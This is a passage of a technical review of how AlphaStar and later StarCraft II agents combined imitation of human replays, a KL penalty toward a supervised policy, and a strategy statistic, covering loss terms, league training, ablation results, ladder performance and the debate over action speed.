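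π(a | s) = π(a₁ | s) · π(a₂ | s, a₁) · π(a₃ | s, a₁, a₂) · …

Here s contains everything the player has observed and done since the start of the game. The network tracks this history with an LSTM, a component that carries memory from one step to the next.

Vinyals and colleagues trained the policy to reduce the KL divergence between the human's action and the policy's output. Because the recorded action is given probability 1, the divergence equals −log π(a), where π(a) is the probability the policy gives that action. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of learning from StarCraft replays, describes the same procedure, with seven parts to each action and a separate loss for each. For example, if the policy gives 0.6 to the type of action the human chose, 0.1 to the units and 0.05 to the location, those three losses are 0.51, 2.30 and 3.00.

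DeepMind then continued training on 16,000 games, less than 2% of the full collection, all of them wins by players rated above 6,200 MMR. This fine-tuning raised the policy's win rate against the Elite bot, one of the game's built-in computer opponents, from 87% to 96% in Protoss-versus-Protoss games. *AlphaStar Unplugged* explains that training on the best games alone would not have been enough, because better players set a better example but a policy trained on fewer games copes less well with new situations. Training on everything first and the best games afterwards gets some of both benefits. Selecting only wins also biased the policy toward winning before reinforcement learning began.

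The resulting policy played better than 84% of people on the public ladder. Vinyals and colleagues cared more about its diversity than its strength, because it would later guide exploration. It could build every unit in the game, and its play varied from one game to the next.

The weighting of replays can matter a great deal. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a smaller program modelled on AlphaStar, which Tencent built to play Zerg. The program's imitation policy beat the Elite bot in 68% of games when trained on unweighted replays, and in 90% when importance sampling gave some games more weight.

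Human games also influenced the design of AlphaStar's network. DeepMind chose and tuned its components by how well they performed in supervised learning. According to *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II* (Yekun, 2019), it did this because imitation is much simpler to evaluate than a population of agents learning from one another, and a design that imitates well will probably also do well in reinforcement learning. A version of AlphaStar that used this network would therefore have depended partly on human games, even if it had been trained entirely by self-play.

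### The strategy statistic z

A policy that imitates hundreds of thousands of games learns many incompatible plans. It might start building an air force because some players do, then switch to ground units because others do at that point. The strategy statistic z gives the policy one plan to follow.

DeepMind computed z from each replay by combining the build order of the first 20 buildings and units with cumulative statistics on what appeared during the game. During supervised training, the policy received z as an extra input, so it learned to predict what a player with a particular plan would do next.

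DeepMind set z to zero in 10% of cases, so the policy learned to predict the human's actions both with and without knowing the plan. AlphaStar played its ladder games with z at zero. In TStarBot-X, setting z to zero made little difference to the imitating policy, which beat the Elite bot 90% of the time whether z was zero or came from a set of 174 plans.

Because z comes from a finished game, it reflects some things the player learned only during that game and may not suit a different opponent. For example, a player may have built anti-air defences only after spotting enemy aircraft, but z includes those defences from the start. If AlphaStar follows the same plan against an opponent without aircraft, it wastes resources.

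DeepMind also used z to train test opponents that followed 17 strategies, including early flying units and a "cannon rush", in which a player builds defensive cannons near the enemy's base at the start of the game. The main agents could then face strategies they had not met in training.

AlphaStar's use of human data is less general than AlphaZero's approach. Vinyals and colleagues say that a variable like z could guide exploration in other domains, but that choosing its contents required knowledge of StarCraft. They also note that imitation needs a large number of human demonstrations, which aren't available for many problems.

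### The full training loss

Reinforcement learning started from a copy of the supervised policy's weights. A win was worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, with no discount for a late win. In symbols, the training loss that Vinyals and colleagues describe is

L = Σᵢ (αᵢ · Pᵢ + βᵢ · Bᵢ) + μ · U + λ · K − η · H,

where the sum covers the win–loss reward and each pseudo-reward for following z. The Greek letters are weights, and training adjusts the network to make L smaller.

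P is the policy loss. For an action a in situation s, it is

P = −ρ · A · log π(a | s, z),

where A is how much better things went than the value function had predicted. If A is positive, reducing P makes the action more probable. AlphaStar learned partly from games that a slightly older version of the policy had played, and ρ corrects for this. It is the current probability of the action divided by its older probability, with a maximum of 1, so an action that the current policy has mostly given up has less effect.

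B is the error in the value function's predictions. Each reward has its own value function, because the chance of winning and the chance of following a plan can be very different. In training, the value functions also took the opponent's observations as input, which made their predictions more accurate. AlphaStar doesn't need the value functions to play, so this gave it no hidden information in its matches.

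U is the "upgoing" policy update, or UPGO. It has the same form as P but changes how later events affect the credit given to earlier actions. Suppose AlphaStar makes a good attack that brings its expected result to 0.4, then blunders and loses. The final result of −1 would count against the attack. When the next action is worse than average, as the blunder is here, UPGO uses the estimate of 0.4 instead, so the attack still gets credit. This helps a program learn from a plan that it carried out only partly well.

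H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness, and subtracting it rewards AlphaStar for spreading probability over more actions. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a policy that gives every action the same probability. That uniform policy is a poor guide to exploration because almost all of the 10^26 possible actions are useless. The KL term K adds a much better guide by pulling AlphaStar's policy toward actions that people might take.

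### How the KL loss acts

The most likely form of the KL loss at each step is

K = KL(h‖π) = Σ h(a | s, z) · log(h(a | s, z) / π(a | s, z)),

where h is the supervised policy and π the learning policy. Since both choose actions in parts, a program can compute the divergence for each part and add them up.

The forward direction of the KL divergence, with the supervised policy first, is an inference. Vinyals and colleagues write only that they minimise the KL divergence "between the supervised and current policy", and they leave the details to the pseudocode published with the article. Forward KL matches that wording, the loss used in supervised training, and the usual form of policy distillation, the technique they cite. The article also gives no value for λ and mentions no extra penalty for the opening minutes of a game, so it doesn't confirm how strong the KL loss was or whether its strength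 changed during a game.

The direction of the KL penalty affects how well it can restore an option the policy has nearly abandoned. Suppose people choose air units 10% of the time in some situation, and the learning policy's probability for them has fallen to 0.1%. The network gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of forward KL raises the score for air units with a strength of h − π, the human probability minus the policy's, which is 0.099. For reverse KL the strength is 0.0047, about a twentieth as much, because that gradient is multiplied by π. Forward KL therefore seems better for preserving rare human strategies, even if the penalty's direction usually matters less than its overall weight.

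AlphaStar's reference policy stayed fixed, unlike the one in AlphaZero's search. After 44 days of training, AlphaStar's loss still penalized divergence from a policy that DeepMind had trained on human replays before reinforcement learning began. This penalty makes it harder for AlphaStar to improve on people's bad choices, but it can also preserve options that self-play would have dropped because the current opponents happen to beat them.

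However, AlphaStar computes the penalty only in situations that come up in its own games. If the policy has stopped building aircraft, the penalty can encourage it to build the hangar, but it can't correct how the policy would fly aircraft, because the policy never has any. The policy may lose that skill as training changes the network's weights for other purposes. The strategy statistic helps because some games reward AlphaStar for following plans that include aircraft.

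AlphaStar also treats the KL as a separate loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. This loss pushes each choice toward human play, but it doesn't penalize an action for leading to a situation where AlphaStar later departs from human play. The earlier limit of 1/λ on the divergence over a whole game assumes that training does penalize such actions, so it doesn't carry over exactly.

Networks with memory pose a further problem, because the supervised policy's prediction depends on its memory of the game. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes two solutions for StarCraft II. The simple one is to give the supervised network the learning network's memory at the start of each training sequence. However, reinforcement learning may have changed how the learning network stores information, so the supervised network may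 not interpret it correctly. The other solution is to run the supervised network alongside the learning network during the game and store its predictions. This gives the supervised network the same memory as if it had been playing, but requires running a second network at every step. Vinyals and colleagues do not say in their article which method AlphaStar used.

The same work reports that an agent trained without the KL penalty developed the most unusual strategy of the three it compares, "presumably" because it had no penalty. One agent is weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect from how the penalty works.

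### Scoring a build order

DeepMind drew a z at random from human data and gave the main agents pseudo-rewards for following it. It scored the build order by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into another.

A real z has 20 items, but this example uses six. The plan is a Protoss opening that leads to an Oracle, a flying unit made at a Stargate.

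| Position | Plan in z | What AlphaStar built |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pylon | Pylon |
| 2 | Gateway | Gateway |
| 3 | Assimilator | Gateway |
| 4 | Cybernetics Core | Assimilator |
| 5 | Stargate | Cybernetics Core |
| 6 | Oracle | Stargate |

Deleting the second Gateway and adding an Oracle at the end turns AlphaStar's list into the plan, so the edit distance is 2. Comparing the lists position by position would give four errors, because the extra Gateway pushes everything after it back one place. Edit distance is more sensible here because it counts only the extra Gateway and the missing Oracle. If the pseudo-reward were the negative of the distance, AlphaStar would score −2, though Vinyals and colleagues do not give the exact scale in the article.

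DeepMind used Hamming distance for the cumulative statistics, which is the number of entries in which two lists of equal length differ. For example, the lists might record whether Zealots, Stalkers, Oracles, Phoenixes and Carriers appeared, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the plan is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and AlphaStar's game gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, the distance is 2, because AlphaStar made no Oracle and added a Carrier. The order in which the units were built doesn't affect this distance.

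An entry that records only whether a unit appeared gives the same credit for one Oracle as for ten, and no credit for using them well. AlphaStar could therefore satisfy part of a plan by building one unit just to earn the credit. The reward for winning discourages this waste, and the KL loss encourages AlphaStar to use the unit as people would.

Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25%. If the build order and the cumulative statistics were the only two types and DeepMind switched them on independently, 6% of games would have rewarded both, 38% only one and 56% neither. In that 56%, AlphaStar could have departed from the human plan without losing any pseudo-reward. This freedom is useful because a plan that worked in one human game can be a bad response to a different opponent. The games with pseudo-rewards made AlphaStar practise strategies it might never have chosen,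 and the others let it learn which of those strategies won.

### Human play as a restart point

Ordinary self-play in StarCraft can cycle through strategies without making progress, so DeepMind trained a league of 12 learning agents, four for each race, and regularly added frozen copies of them as opponents. By the end of training, the league had grown to almost 900 players.

Each race had one main agent, the kind that DeepMind later entered on the ladder. Main agents played against themselves and past players in the league, and more often against the players that beat them most. Each race also had one main exploiter, which trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and two league exploiters, which looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. An exploiter could be useful with only one attack that worked, because the main agents then had to learn to stop it.

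All 12 agents started from the supervised policy. DeepMind reset the exploiters to it during training but never reset the main agents. A main exploiter joined the league once it had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps if it had not. DeepMind then reset its weights to the supervised policy's. At the speed Vinyals and colleagues report, about 50,000 steps per second, 4 billion steps take about 22 hours. A league exploiter joined after beating every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps, and had a 25% chance of being reset each time.

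An exploiter that has just found a successful trick would probably keep refining it. Resetting it to the supervised policy, which can play many human strategies, may lead it to find a different weakness. This also saves a lot of time compared with starting from random weights, because the supervised policy can already run an economy and control an army. An exploiter starting from random weights would probably spend its whole day of training on these basics.

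Starting from human play also affects which weaknesses the exploiters are likely to find. Attacks that a human might try are close to the exploiters' starting point, but a day may be too short to discover attacks that no human would consider. This is a sensible priority for a program that will play people, though it gives less protection against opponents like the one that trapped KataGo in positions people rarely create.

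The resets also do not guarantee variety. Han and colleagues copied AlphaStar's league as closely as they could, but their system generated games at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and learned from them at 1/30. Within a few days, their main agent settled on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few kinds of units. Han and colleagues suspected that too little exploration was the cause.

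They addressed this by using more human data. They divided the replays by unit or strategy, fine-tuned a copy of the supervised policy on each group, and started some exploiters from these specialists. The league then produced a much wider range of units and strategies. This suggests that agents need different starting points unless there is enough computation for them to diverge from a single general human policy.

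### What the penalty was for

Vinyals and colleagues say they used human data to help exploration, preserve a variety of strategies throughout training, and make AlphaStar robust against the ways people were likely to play. Similarity to people was mainly a means to these goals. Jacob and colleagues contrast this with their own use of a KL term during search, where the goal itself was to predict human play more accurately.

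Safety was not among the reasons for the KL penalty. In its January announcement, DeepMind suggested that AlphaStar's training methods could help make AI safe and robust, but it meant the league, which searches for strategies that are "most reliable and least likely to go wrong". Choi writes that an agent in the real world would have to act in a "human-aligned way", but he is comparing StarCraft with real problems and doesn't present the KL penalty as a solution.

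DeepMind credited human data with making AlphaStar control the game more like a person. AlphaStar could select any set of units anywhere on the map, and outside its camera view it could target locations more accurately than people can. Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, and they attribute this to "the human prior". Their explanation is plausible, since people could not have demonstrated actions that their controls don't allow, but the article reports no experiment that tests it. In January, DeepMind had similarly attributed AlphaStar's moderate number of actions per minute partly to its training on replays.

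### Where the penalty came from

The KL loss comes from policy distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the action probabilities of another, the teacher. The research that Yekun summarises used it to compress a large game-playing network into a much smaller one, or to combine several specialists into one network that could play all their games. A KL loss trains the student to match the probabilities of all the teacher's actions, because copying only the most probable one would lose information when several actions were almost equally good.

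In these uses of distillation, the student succeeds by matching an expert teacher. AlphaStar's student soon became stronger than its teacher but still had to keep the teacher's range of strategies, so DeepMind combined distillation with rewards for winning. AlphaGo's search could choose a different move from the one its supervised policy favored during a game, but in AlphaStar, training had to balance human habits against winning.

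Some of this was already in place when AlphaStar beat two professional players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each in matches DeepMind announced in January 2019. That version played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map, after 14 days of league training. It started from a supervised policy that beat the Elite bot in 95% of games, and DeepMind listed policy distillation as part of its training. This was probably the same penalty toward the supervised policy that the later version used, but DeepMind didn't identify the teacher in the announcement.

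The announcement doesn't mention z. To keep the league diverse, DeepMind gave agents individual goals, such as beating a particular competitor or building more of a certain unit. A preference for one unit can push an agent into unfamiliar strategies, but it doesn't specify what else to build or in what order. The plans that DeepMind later took from human replays specified both.

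## What the tests of AlphaStar show about its human data

AlphaStar's rating on the public ladder reflects the combined effect of its human data, its league of opponents and 44 days of computation. DeepMind trained smaller versions of the program with less human data to find out what that data contributed.

### The human-data ablation

The smaller versions played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. Those that used reinforcement learning trained for 10^10 steps, in leagues with main agents but no exploiters. DeepMind estimated each version's rating from 11,000 full games against a fixed pool of opponents, on a scale where a bot that never acts is rated 0. Vinyals and colleagues report the following ratings.

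| Version | Rating | Expected win rate against the version above |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 | – |
| Supervised policy alone | 936 | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning from the supervised policy | 1,020 | 58% |
| The same with the KL penalty | 1,400 | 83% |
| The same with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 | 64% |

The win rates come from the normal-curve form of the article's own rating formula,

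P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / 400),

where r_A and r_B are the two ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The KL penalty added 380 points, for example, and Φ(0.95) is 0.83. A logistic curve with the same scale would give lower win rates, and the ordinary Elo formula would give higher ones, so a point here is not worth the same as a point in AlphaGo's ratings.

Without human data, reinforcement learning produced a very weak player. StarCraft's built-in "very easy" opponent, rated 418 on this scale, should beat it about three times out of four. Under the rating formula, the player trained without human data has only a 65% chance of beating the bot that does nothing.

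Starting from the supervised policy solved this problem, but without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning then added only 84 points in 10^10 steps. With the penalty, AlphaStar gained 464 points over the supervised policy in the same number of steps. AlphaGo's reinforcement-learned policy also had no KL penalty, yet it beat its starting point in more than 80% of games.

DeepMind suggested a likely reason when it announced the results in October 2019. Ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on the strategies that are easiest to improve. The neglected strategies then look worse than they are, and the program abandons them. Such a program may keep improving against itself and still lose to other kinds of opponent. The test pool contained many kinds, including the agents that DeepMind had trained to follow 17 chosen strategies. If this explanation is right, the penalty made AlphaStar stronger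 by keeping its play varied.

### What the ablation leaves open

DeepMind added the components one after another. The article has no version with z but without the penalty, or with the penalty but a random start, so the gains of 380 and 140 points depend on the order in which the components were added. The penalty and z both keep a variety of strategies in training, so z might have added more than 140 points if DeepMind had added it before the penalty. Vinyals and colleagues also don't report repeated training runs. Playing 11,000 games makes each rating precise, but the same training could produce a somewhat stronger or weaker program if repeated.

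A single rating is a rough summary of strength in a game where strategies beat one another in cycles. Based on the built-in Elite bot's rating of 603, the supervised policy should beat it about 80% of the time. In direct tests, the policy won 87% of games even before fine-tuning.

The choice of opponents may also have favoured agents trained on human data. Besides the strategy-following agents, the pool contained 40 early agents from the full league, all of which had started from a policy trained on replays. A program that had found good but unfamiliar ways to play might therefore be rated too low. This is unlikely to explain the rating of 149, though, because the very easy bot doesn't play like AlphaStar either and still got a higher rating.

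The short training time is a more serious limitation. At the 50,000 steps per second that Vinyals and colleagues report, 10^10 steps take a little over two days, about 5% of the time that the final main agents trained. AlphaGo Zero overtook a human-trained player within a day, but StarCraft could take much longer. DeepMind wrote that without prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies, even with a diverse league of main agents and exploiters. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the version without human data had no exploiters to train against and its training stopped early.

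In the same setup, removing both the KL penalty and z lowered the rating by 520 points. By comparison, drawing opponents evenly from all past players, instead of mixing self-play with games against the hardest ones, lowered it by 397, and cutting the limit on actions to a tenth lowered it by 395. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the league raised the main agents' rating by 284 points, to 1,824. The exploiters' contribution also depended partly on human data, because they started from the supervised policy and often returned to it.

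### Results on the ladder

The full program played on Battle.net, StarCraft II's online matchmaking service. The supervised policies averaged a matchmaking rating (MMR) of 3,699 there, and the final agents were rated more than 2,000 points higher for every race.

| Race | Supervised policy | Final agent | Final agent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
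| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

A player with a lead of d rating points on the ladder has about a Φ(d/568) chance of winning, so a final agent should almost never lose to the supervised policy it started from. Terran had the strongest supervised policy of the three races, but Protoss had the strongest final agent.

With z at zero in these games, nobody had chosen AlphaStar's openings, and human games could influence its play only through its trained weights.

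These results put AlphaStar among professional players but not above them. To check their rating method, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to the last 200 matches of Dario "TLO" Wünsch, one of the two professionals an earlier version of AlphaStar had beaten in December 2018. They estimated his rating at 6,334, slightly above AlphaStar's best. AlphaZero, in contrast, played Go far above human level.

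Thirty games per race also leave some uncertainty. In *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, Liu (2021) found from the 90 published replays of the final agents that one of the 25 Protoss wins came when the opponent quit after a second. AlphaStar played under an anonymous account, so its opponents had little chance to study it and return with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches don't directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist repeated attempts to exploit it.

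### The dispute over speed

When DeepMind announced AlphaStar's first matches against professionals in January 2019, an argument began about how humanlike its control of the game was. AlphaStar made fewer actions per minute than its opponents on average, but players objected that this average hid what happened in battles. In one game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged about 180 actions per minute to his 270, but its rate rose to nearly 500 in the decisive fight, where it controlled its units with great precision. MaNa was fastest early on, when he was switching rapidly between his workers and his main building, with little effect.

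Professionals often make such redundant inputs, known as spam-clicking, partly to warm up their hands. One suggestion at the time was that AlphaStar had learned the habit from human replays. If so, a strict limit on its actions would have left it too few useful ones, so DeepMind would have had to set a generous limit, which AlphaStar could use for extremely fast control in battle.

For the ladder games, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. Moving the camera or giving an order to a unit counted as one action. The game's own counter could record an order as three actions, for selecting the unit, choosing the ability and choosing the target, so AlphaStar could briefly reach nearly 800 actions per minute on that counter. It also took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw, in addition to the time it chose to wait before looking again.

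StarCraft also counts effective actions, which leave out repeated clicks that change nothing. The table gives the range across the three races.

| Measure | AlphaStar | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average actions per minute | 200–259 | 234–317 |
| Average effective actions per minute | 183–211 | 165–205 |
| 99.9th percentile of effective actions per minute | 487–655 | 671–1,259 |

AlphaStar's peak action rate was lower than people's, but its average rate of useful actions was slightly higher. About 9% to 19% of its actions were redundant, compared with 30% to 35% of people's. The final agents therefore spam-clicked much less than the players they had learned from. This doesn't show what the 2018 version had learned, since DeepMind changed both the limits and the training after that version.

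Liu argues that the average understates AlphaStar's advantage because people use a larger share of their actions to move the camera. Liu multiplies each side's effective actions per minute by the share of actions that weren't camera moves, which gives 124 for the Protoss agent and 78 for its opponents, a 58% advantage. But DeepMind notes that the game doesn't include camera moves in its count of actions per minute. If the count of effective actions also excludes them, Liu has subtracted them twice, and the advantage is 18% (182 against 154).

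### What the limits did and what imitation did

The action limits, delays and restricted camera view would have applied to any agent, however DeepMind trained it. Human data could affect only what AlphaStar did within those limits, such as how often it acted and how it selected units.

Two of DeepMind's experiments help separate these influences. When DeepMind applied the action limit to the supervised policy, the policy did no worse against a copy of itself without the limit. A policy that only imitated people apparently had little need for more actions than the limit allowed, which supports DeepMind's view that training on replays kept AlphaStar's action rate moderate.

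In the second experiment, DeepMind removed the limit during reinforcement learning. The rating fell from 1,540 to 1,392, and Vinyals and colleagues suspect that the agent refined its control of units instead of learning diverse strategies. Nothing in the article suggests that DeepMind also removed the KL penalty for this test. If Vinyals and colleagues are right, the penalty did not stop the agent from exploiting speed once the limit was gone. The agent's action rate would show this more directly, but the article doesn't give it. Halving the limit lowered the rating by only four points, so AlphaStar did not depend on using its full allowance.

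The evidence about unit selection and targeting is weaker. Vinyals and colleagues credit "the human prior" with keeping AlphaStar from exploiting its advantages over people in these two skills, citing a statement by Wünsch, a co-author who advised DeepMind on the limits. He wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman", and that a person could theoretically match it. When he attacked in several places at once, it did not always notice everything.

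Wünsch's judgment is useful because he had also played against the 2018 version. He attributes the change to the new limits, and the missed attacks specifically to the camera. He doesn't mention off-screen selection or precise targeting. His statement supports the claim that AlphaStar felt fair to play against, but not that human data was the reason.

Liu thinks the final agents still benefited from superhuman precision. In one replay, AlphaStar used its workers to fight off Zerglings, which are small, fast attackers, while selecting injured workers from a crowd of overlapping units and sending them to safety. Liu expects a sensible person to retreat there, because a few misplaced clicks would be disastrous. Even if AlphaStar clicks no faster than a person, its accuracy can make plans worthwhile that would be too risky for people.

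### Narrow strategies and weak adaptation

AlphaStar's choice of units narrowed during reinforcement learning. In self-play games, the supervised policy could build every Protoss unit, while the final agent relied on a smaller selection.

Liu examined the ladder games and found even less variety in the openings. The Protoss agent attacked its opponent's workers with Adepts and then with Oracles in 27 of 30 games. The Zerg agent built a second base and then Ravagers in 28 of 30. The Terran agent varied more, but used Hellions in 22 of its 30 games. Strong human players vary their openings so that opponents can't prepare for them. AlphaStar didn't need to do this on the ladder, because it played anonymously and rarely met the same person twice.

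A KL penalty can allow this kind of narrowing because a player chooses an opening in only a few decisions. Suppose that one human player in 20 uses a certain opening and AlphaStar uses it 99% of the time. The divergence from that choice is about three nats for reverse KL and four for forward KL. Averaged over a thousand decisions, that is only 0.003 or 0.004 nats per decision, so the penalty can stay small.

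The narrow play on the ladder also doesn't prove that AlphaStar had lost its other strategies. The pseudo-rewards had trained it to follow many human strategies, and DeepMind says each race's network could represent many strategies. With z set to zero, AlphaStar could play whatever had worked best in training. A ladder test with many different values of z could have shown how much variety remained and how much it weakened AlphaStar's play, but DeepMind did not report one.

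Players who met AlphaStar on the ladder also complained that it scouted little and stuck to failing plans. Liu's records partly support these complaints. The Protoss agent sent a worker to scout in 15 of its 30 games, but never against another Protoss player. The Terran agent did so in five games, all against Terran. The Zerg agent never did. It scouted with its slow-flying Overlords instead, as human players often do, but Overlords can arrive too late to reveal an early attack.

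At least four of the final agents' 29 losses involved a cannon rush. This was one of the strategies DeepMind had trained test opponents to use, and AlphaStar could defend against ordinary versions of it. In one loss, the human built a cannon in a narrow space behind two other buildings. AlphaStar split its workers between the targets and failed to destroy the cannon in time.

AlphaStar's other failures included mistakes that experienced players would rarely make. In one game, a Zerg opponent defended with Lurkers, which can attack while invisible. AlphaStar had lost its Observer, a unit that can detect them, and never replaced it, so its army advanced and retreated for several minutes. In another game, the Terran agent spent about five minutes trying to build on ground covered by Zerg creep, where Terran buildings cannot stand. Either the supervised policy had not learned the right responses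 from experienced players, or later training had overridden them.

A direct test of how human the final agent's individual actions are would be to measure how well it predicts players' actions in replays it has not seen. DeepMind had done this for AlphaGo Zero with professional Go games. Vinyals and colleagues report neither this result for the final AlphaStar agents nor those agents' KL divergence from the supervised policy. Comparing versions trained with and without the KL penalty would show whether the penalty made individual actions more human, apart from its effect on strength.

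### Did AlphaStar use too much human data?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) make almost the opposite criticism in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, which describes their small, open-source reproduction of AlphaStar. They argue that AlphaStar's heavy use of human data makes an agent more likely to imitate people than to explore new strategies. In the separate analysis of the replays, Liu argues that the pseudo-rewards encourage AlphaStar to copy a human plan, and that the KL penalty makes training more stable but discourages exploration. Liu would like the next programs to use human replays only to train an initial policy, and eventually not at all.

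The criticism is right that a fixed reference policy penalises good departures from human play as well as bad ones. But neither work tests the criticism by training with less human data, and DeepMind's ablation suggests that human data was useful beyond the initial policy. Using replays only for the initial policy, as Liu recommends, gave a rating of 1,020, compared with 1,540 when DeepMind also used the penalty and z. Exploring near human play was more productive than exploring freely, at least in the first 10^10 steps.

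The league results are the best evidence that AlphaStar did more than imitate humans. The mix of units that agents built kept changing during the 44 days of training, and the exploiters tried new combinations quickly. DeepMind also calculated which mixture of the league's players would be hardest to exploit at each point in training. The mixture consisted mostly of recent players. One player stayed in the mixture for five days before it was completely dominated by newer ones. AlphaStar kept finding ways to beat its earlier strategies, even though the human reference policy never changed.

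Two professionals who had helped DeepMind also thought AlphaStar's play was original. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said its strategies and style were "entirely its own", and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz said it had developed strategies different from those of human players. DeepMind published these remarks in its own announcement, so they are not independent reviews. They also weaken the case that AlphaStar was humanlike, since both describe strategies unlike those of people.

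None of this shows that the penalty was still helping at the end of training. Guidance from human play helps most when a program can't yet carry out a complex plan, but once it can, that guidance may keep it from improving on the plan. DeepMind could have tested this by lowering the penalty's weight late in training and checking whether the agents became stronger or lost their defences against common human strategies, but Vinyals and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

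## After AlphaStar: which systems kept the penalty and which did not, 2020 to 2026

Most teams that built similar agents after AlphaStar copied its basic method of training a policy on human games, then improving it with reinforcement learning while penalising it for moving away from the initial policy. Few of them tested the penalty's effect by removing it. The useful evidence comes from a handful of runs in which a team loosened the penalty, added a different reference policy or left the penalty out.

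### StarCraft II on smaller budgets

*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) described a Terran agent that processed about 800 steps per second in training, compared with AlphaStar's 50,000. Han and colleagues at Tencent built a Zerg agent, TStarBot-X, also with far less computation than AlphaStar. Like DeepMind, both teams used human replays for the starting policy, the KL penalty and the plans in z. Neither trained a version without the penalty or without z.

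SCC's imitation stage needed few human games. With 4,638 replays, the policy's best win rate against the built-in Elite bot was slightly above 70%, about the same as with 105,034 replays. Using replays from better players helped more than adding replays. A policy trained on 17,173 replays from players rated above 5,300 reached about 85%, roughly ten points more than one trained on a similar number of replays from a wider range of players. The large collection helped only when the team also used larger training batches, and the final supervised policy won about 97% of its games.

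Wang and colleagues also checked whether this policy followed human strategies. They compared 400 of its games with 400 human ones on the number of bases, workers and barracks and on the share of Marines among the units trained. The distributions had similar shapes. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison after reinforcement learning, which would have shown how well the KL penalty kept the policy from "deviating from humans", their reason for adding it.

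The agent did deviate in at least two ways. During reinforcement learning, its average action rate rose from 250 per minute to around 400, and its peak from below 600 to below 1,000, though these rates were still comparable to those of top players. SCC chooses how long to wait before each new observation, so a penalty on all its choices should have directly discouraged the increase. SCC also won a live match against the professional TIME using large numbers of landed Vikings, aircraft that can transform to fight on the ground. Human players seldom use Vikings this way, though some then adopted the strategy. As with AlphaStar's openings, a few unusual decisions can produce an unusual game while increasing KL only slightly.

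The pseudo-rewards have somewhat better support. SCC's exploiters, which trained to beat the main agents, struggled to find the "reaper rush", a common early attack, when rewarded only for winning. The team then started exploiters from the current main agent and also rewarded them for following a human plan for the rush. These exploiters became much stronger at the rush, and the main agents learned to defend against it. Because the team changed both the starting point and the reward, this isn't a clean test of z, but it fits DeepMind's argument that human games contain plans a program would rarely find by itself.

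### When the human policy is too weak

A fixed penalty holds an agent back more when the human policy plays poorly, because more of the possible improvements require moving away from that policy. AlphaStar's supervised policy had reached Diamond, a fairly high league on the public ladder, while TStarBot-X's supervised policy often lost to players one league lower, in Platinum. Han and colleagues concluded that keeping TStarBot-X's main agent close to such a weak policy prevented the agent from improving efficiently.

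They responded with a second KL term, which pulled the agent toward its version from the previous learning period, about 12 hours earlier, but only in the first four minutes of each game. They switched it on for the last 15 days of a 57-day run, and the agent's strength then rose faster. The faster rise could have had other causes, but in experiments of seven days each, adding the term also clearly improved the league's results against a copy of AlphaStar's setup.

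Why a second restriction should speed up learning isn't obvious. Let h be the human policy, p the agent's earlier policy and π the current one. If both penalties use forward KL, with weights λ₁ and λ₂, then

λ₁ · KL(h‖π) + λ₂ · KL(p‖π) = (λ₁ + λ₂) · KL(m‖π) + constant,

where m = (λ₁h + λ₂p) / (λ₁ + λ₂).

The two penalties therefore act like one stronger penalty toward a blend of the two policies. Suppose people choose an action 30% of the time and the earlier agent chose it 90% of the time. With equal weights, the blend gives it 60%. The blend shifts as the agent improves, but the published loss keeps the original penalty toward human play at full strength. The benefit may have come from steadier training rather than from freedom to leave human play. Replacing the human penalty entirely would have distinguished these explanations.

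TStarBot-X also used a KL loss to teach handwritten rules. When the agent saw enemy aircraft, for example, the loss pushed it toward constructing a building that would let it produce defenders against them. These rules made the actions they favored more common but strengthened the league only slightly. The finished agent lost one of 12 games against players ranked Grandmaster, the ladder's top rank, and one of them praised the variety of its strategies. That variety can't be credited to human data alone, because the rules, the exploiters and the second penalty also helped train the agent.

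### An unusual agent that still trained on human games

The small StarCraft study mentioned earlier, *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, appears at first to show what happens without a KL penalty. Working on a single computer, Michał Opanowicz compared three ways to stabilise reinforcement learning. Two used a KL penalty toward the supervised policy and differed in how they handled that policy's memory. The third had no KL penalty, and its agent used an unusual strategy of building several Gateways, producing about ten basic soldiers and attacking in small waves as early as it could.

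This agent still learned from human games throughout training, alternating between learning from rewards and predicting players' actions in replays. The KL penalty corrected the other agents in situations from their own games. Replay training corrected this one in situations that people had reached, and an agent that rushes every game quickly leaves those situations.

Opanowicz then tested each agent in 100 games against each race at each difficulty. Adding up the three races gives these totals.

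| Training | Wins in 300 games, Medium bot | Wins in 300 games, Hard bot |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, after fine-tuning | 60 | 5 |
| Rewards plus replay training, no KL penalty | 151 | 44 |
| KL penalty, memory copied from the learning agent | 168 | 28 |
| KL penalty, separate memory | 192 | 12 |

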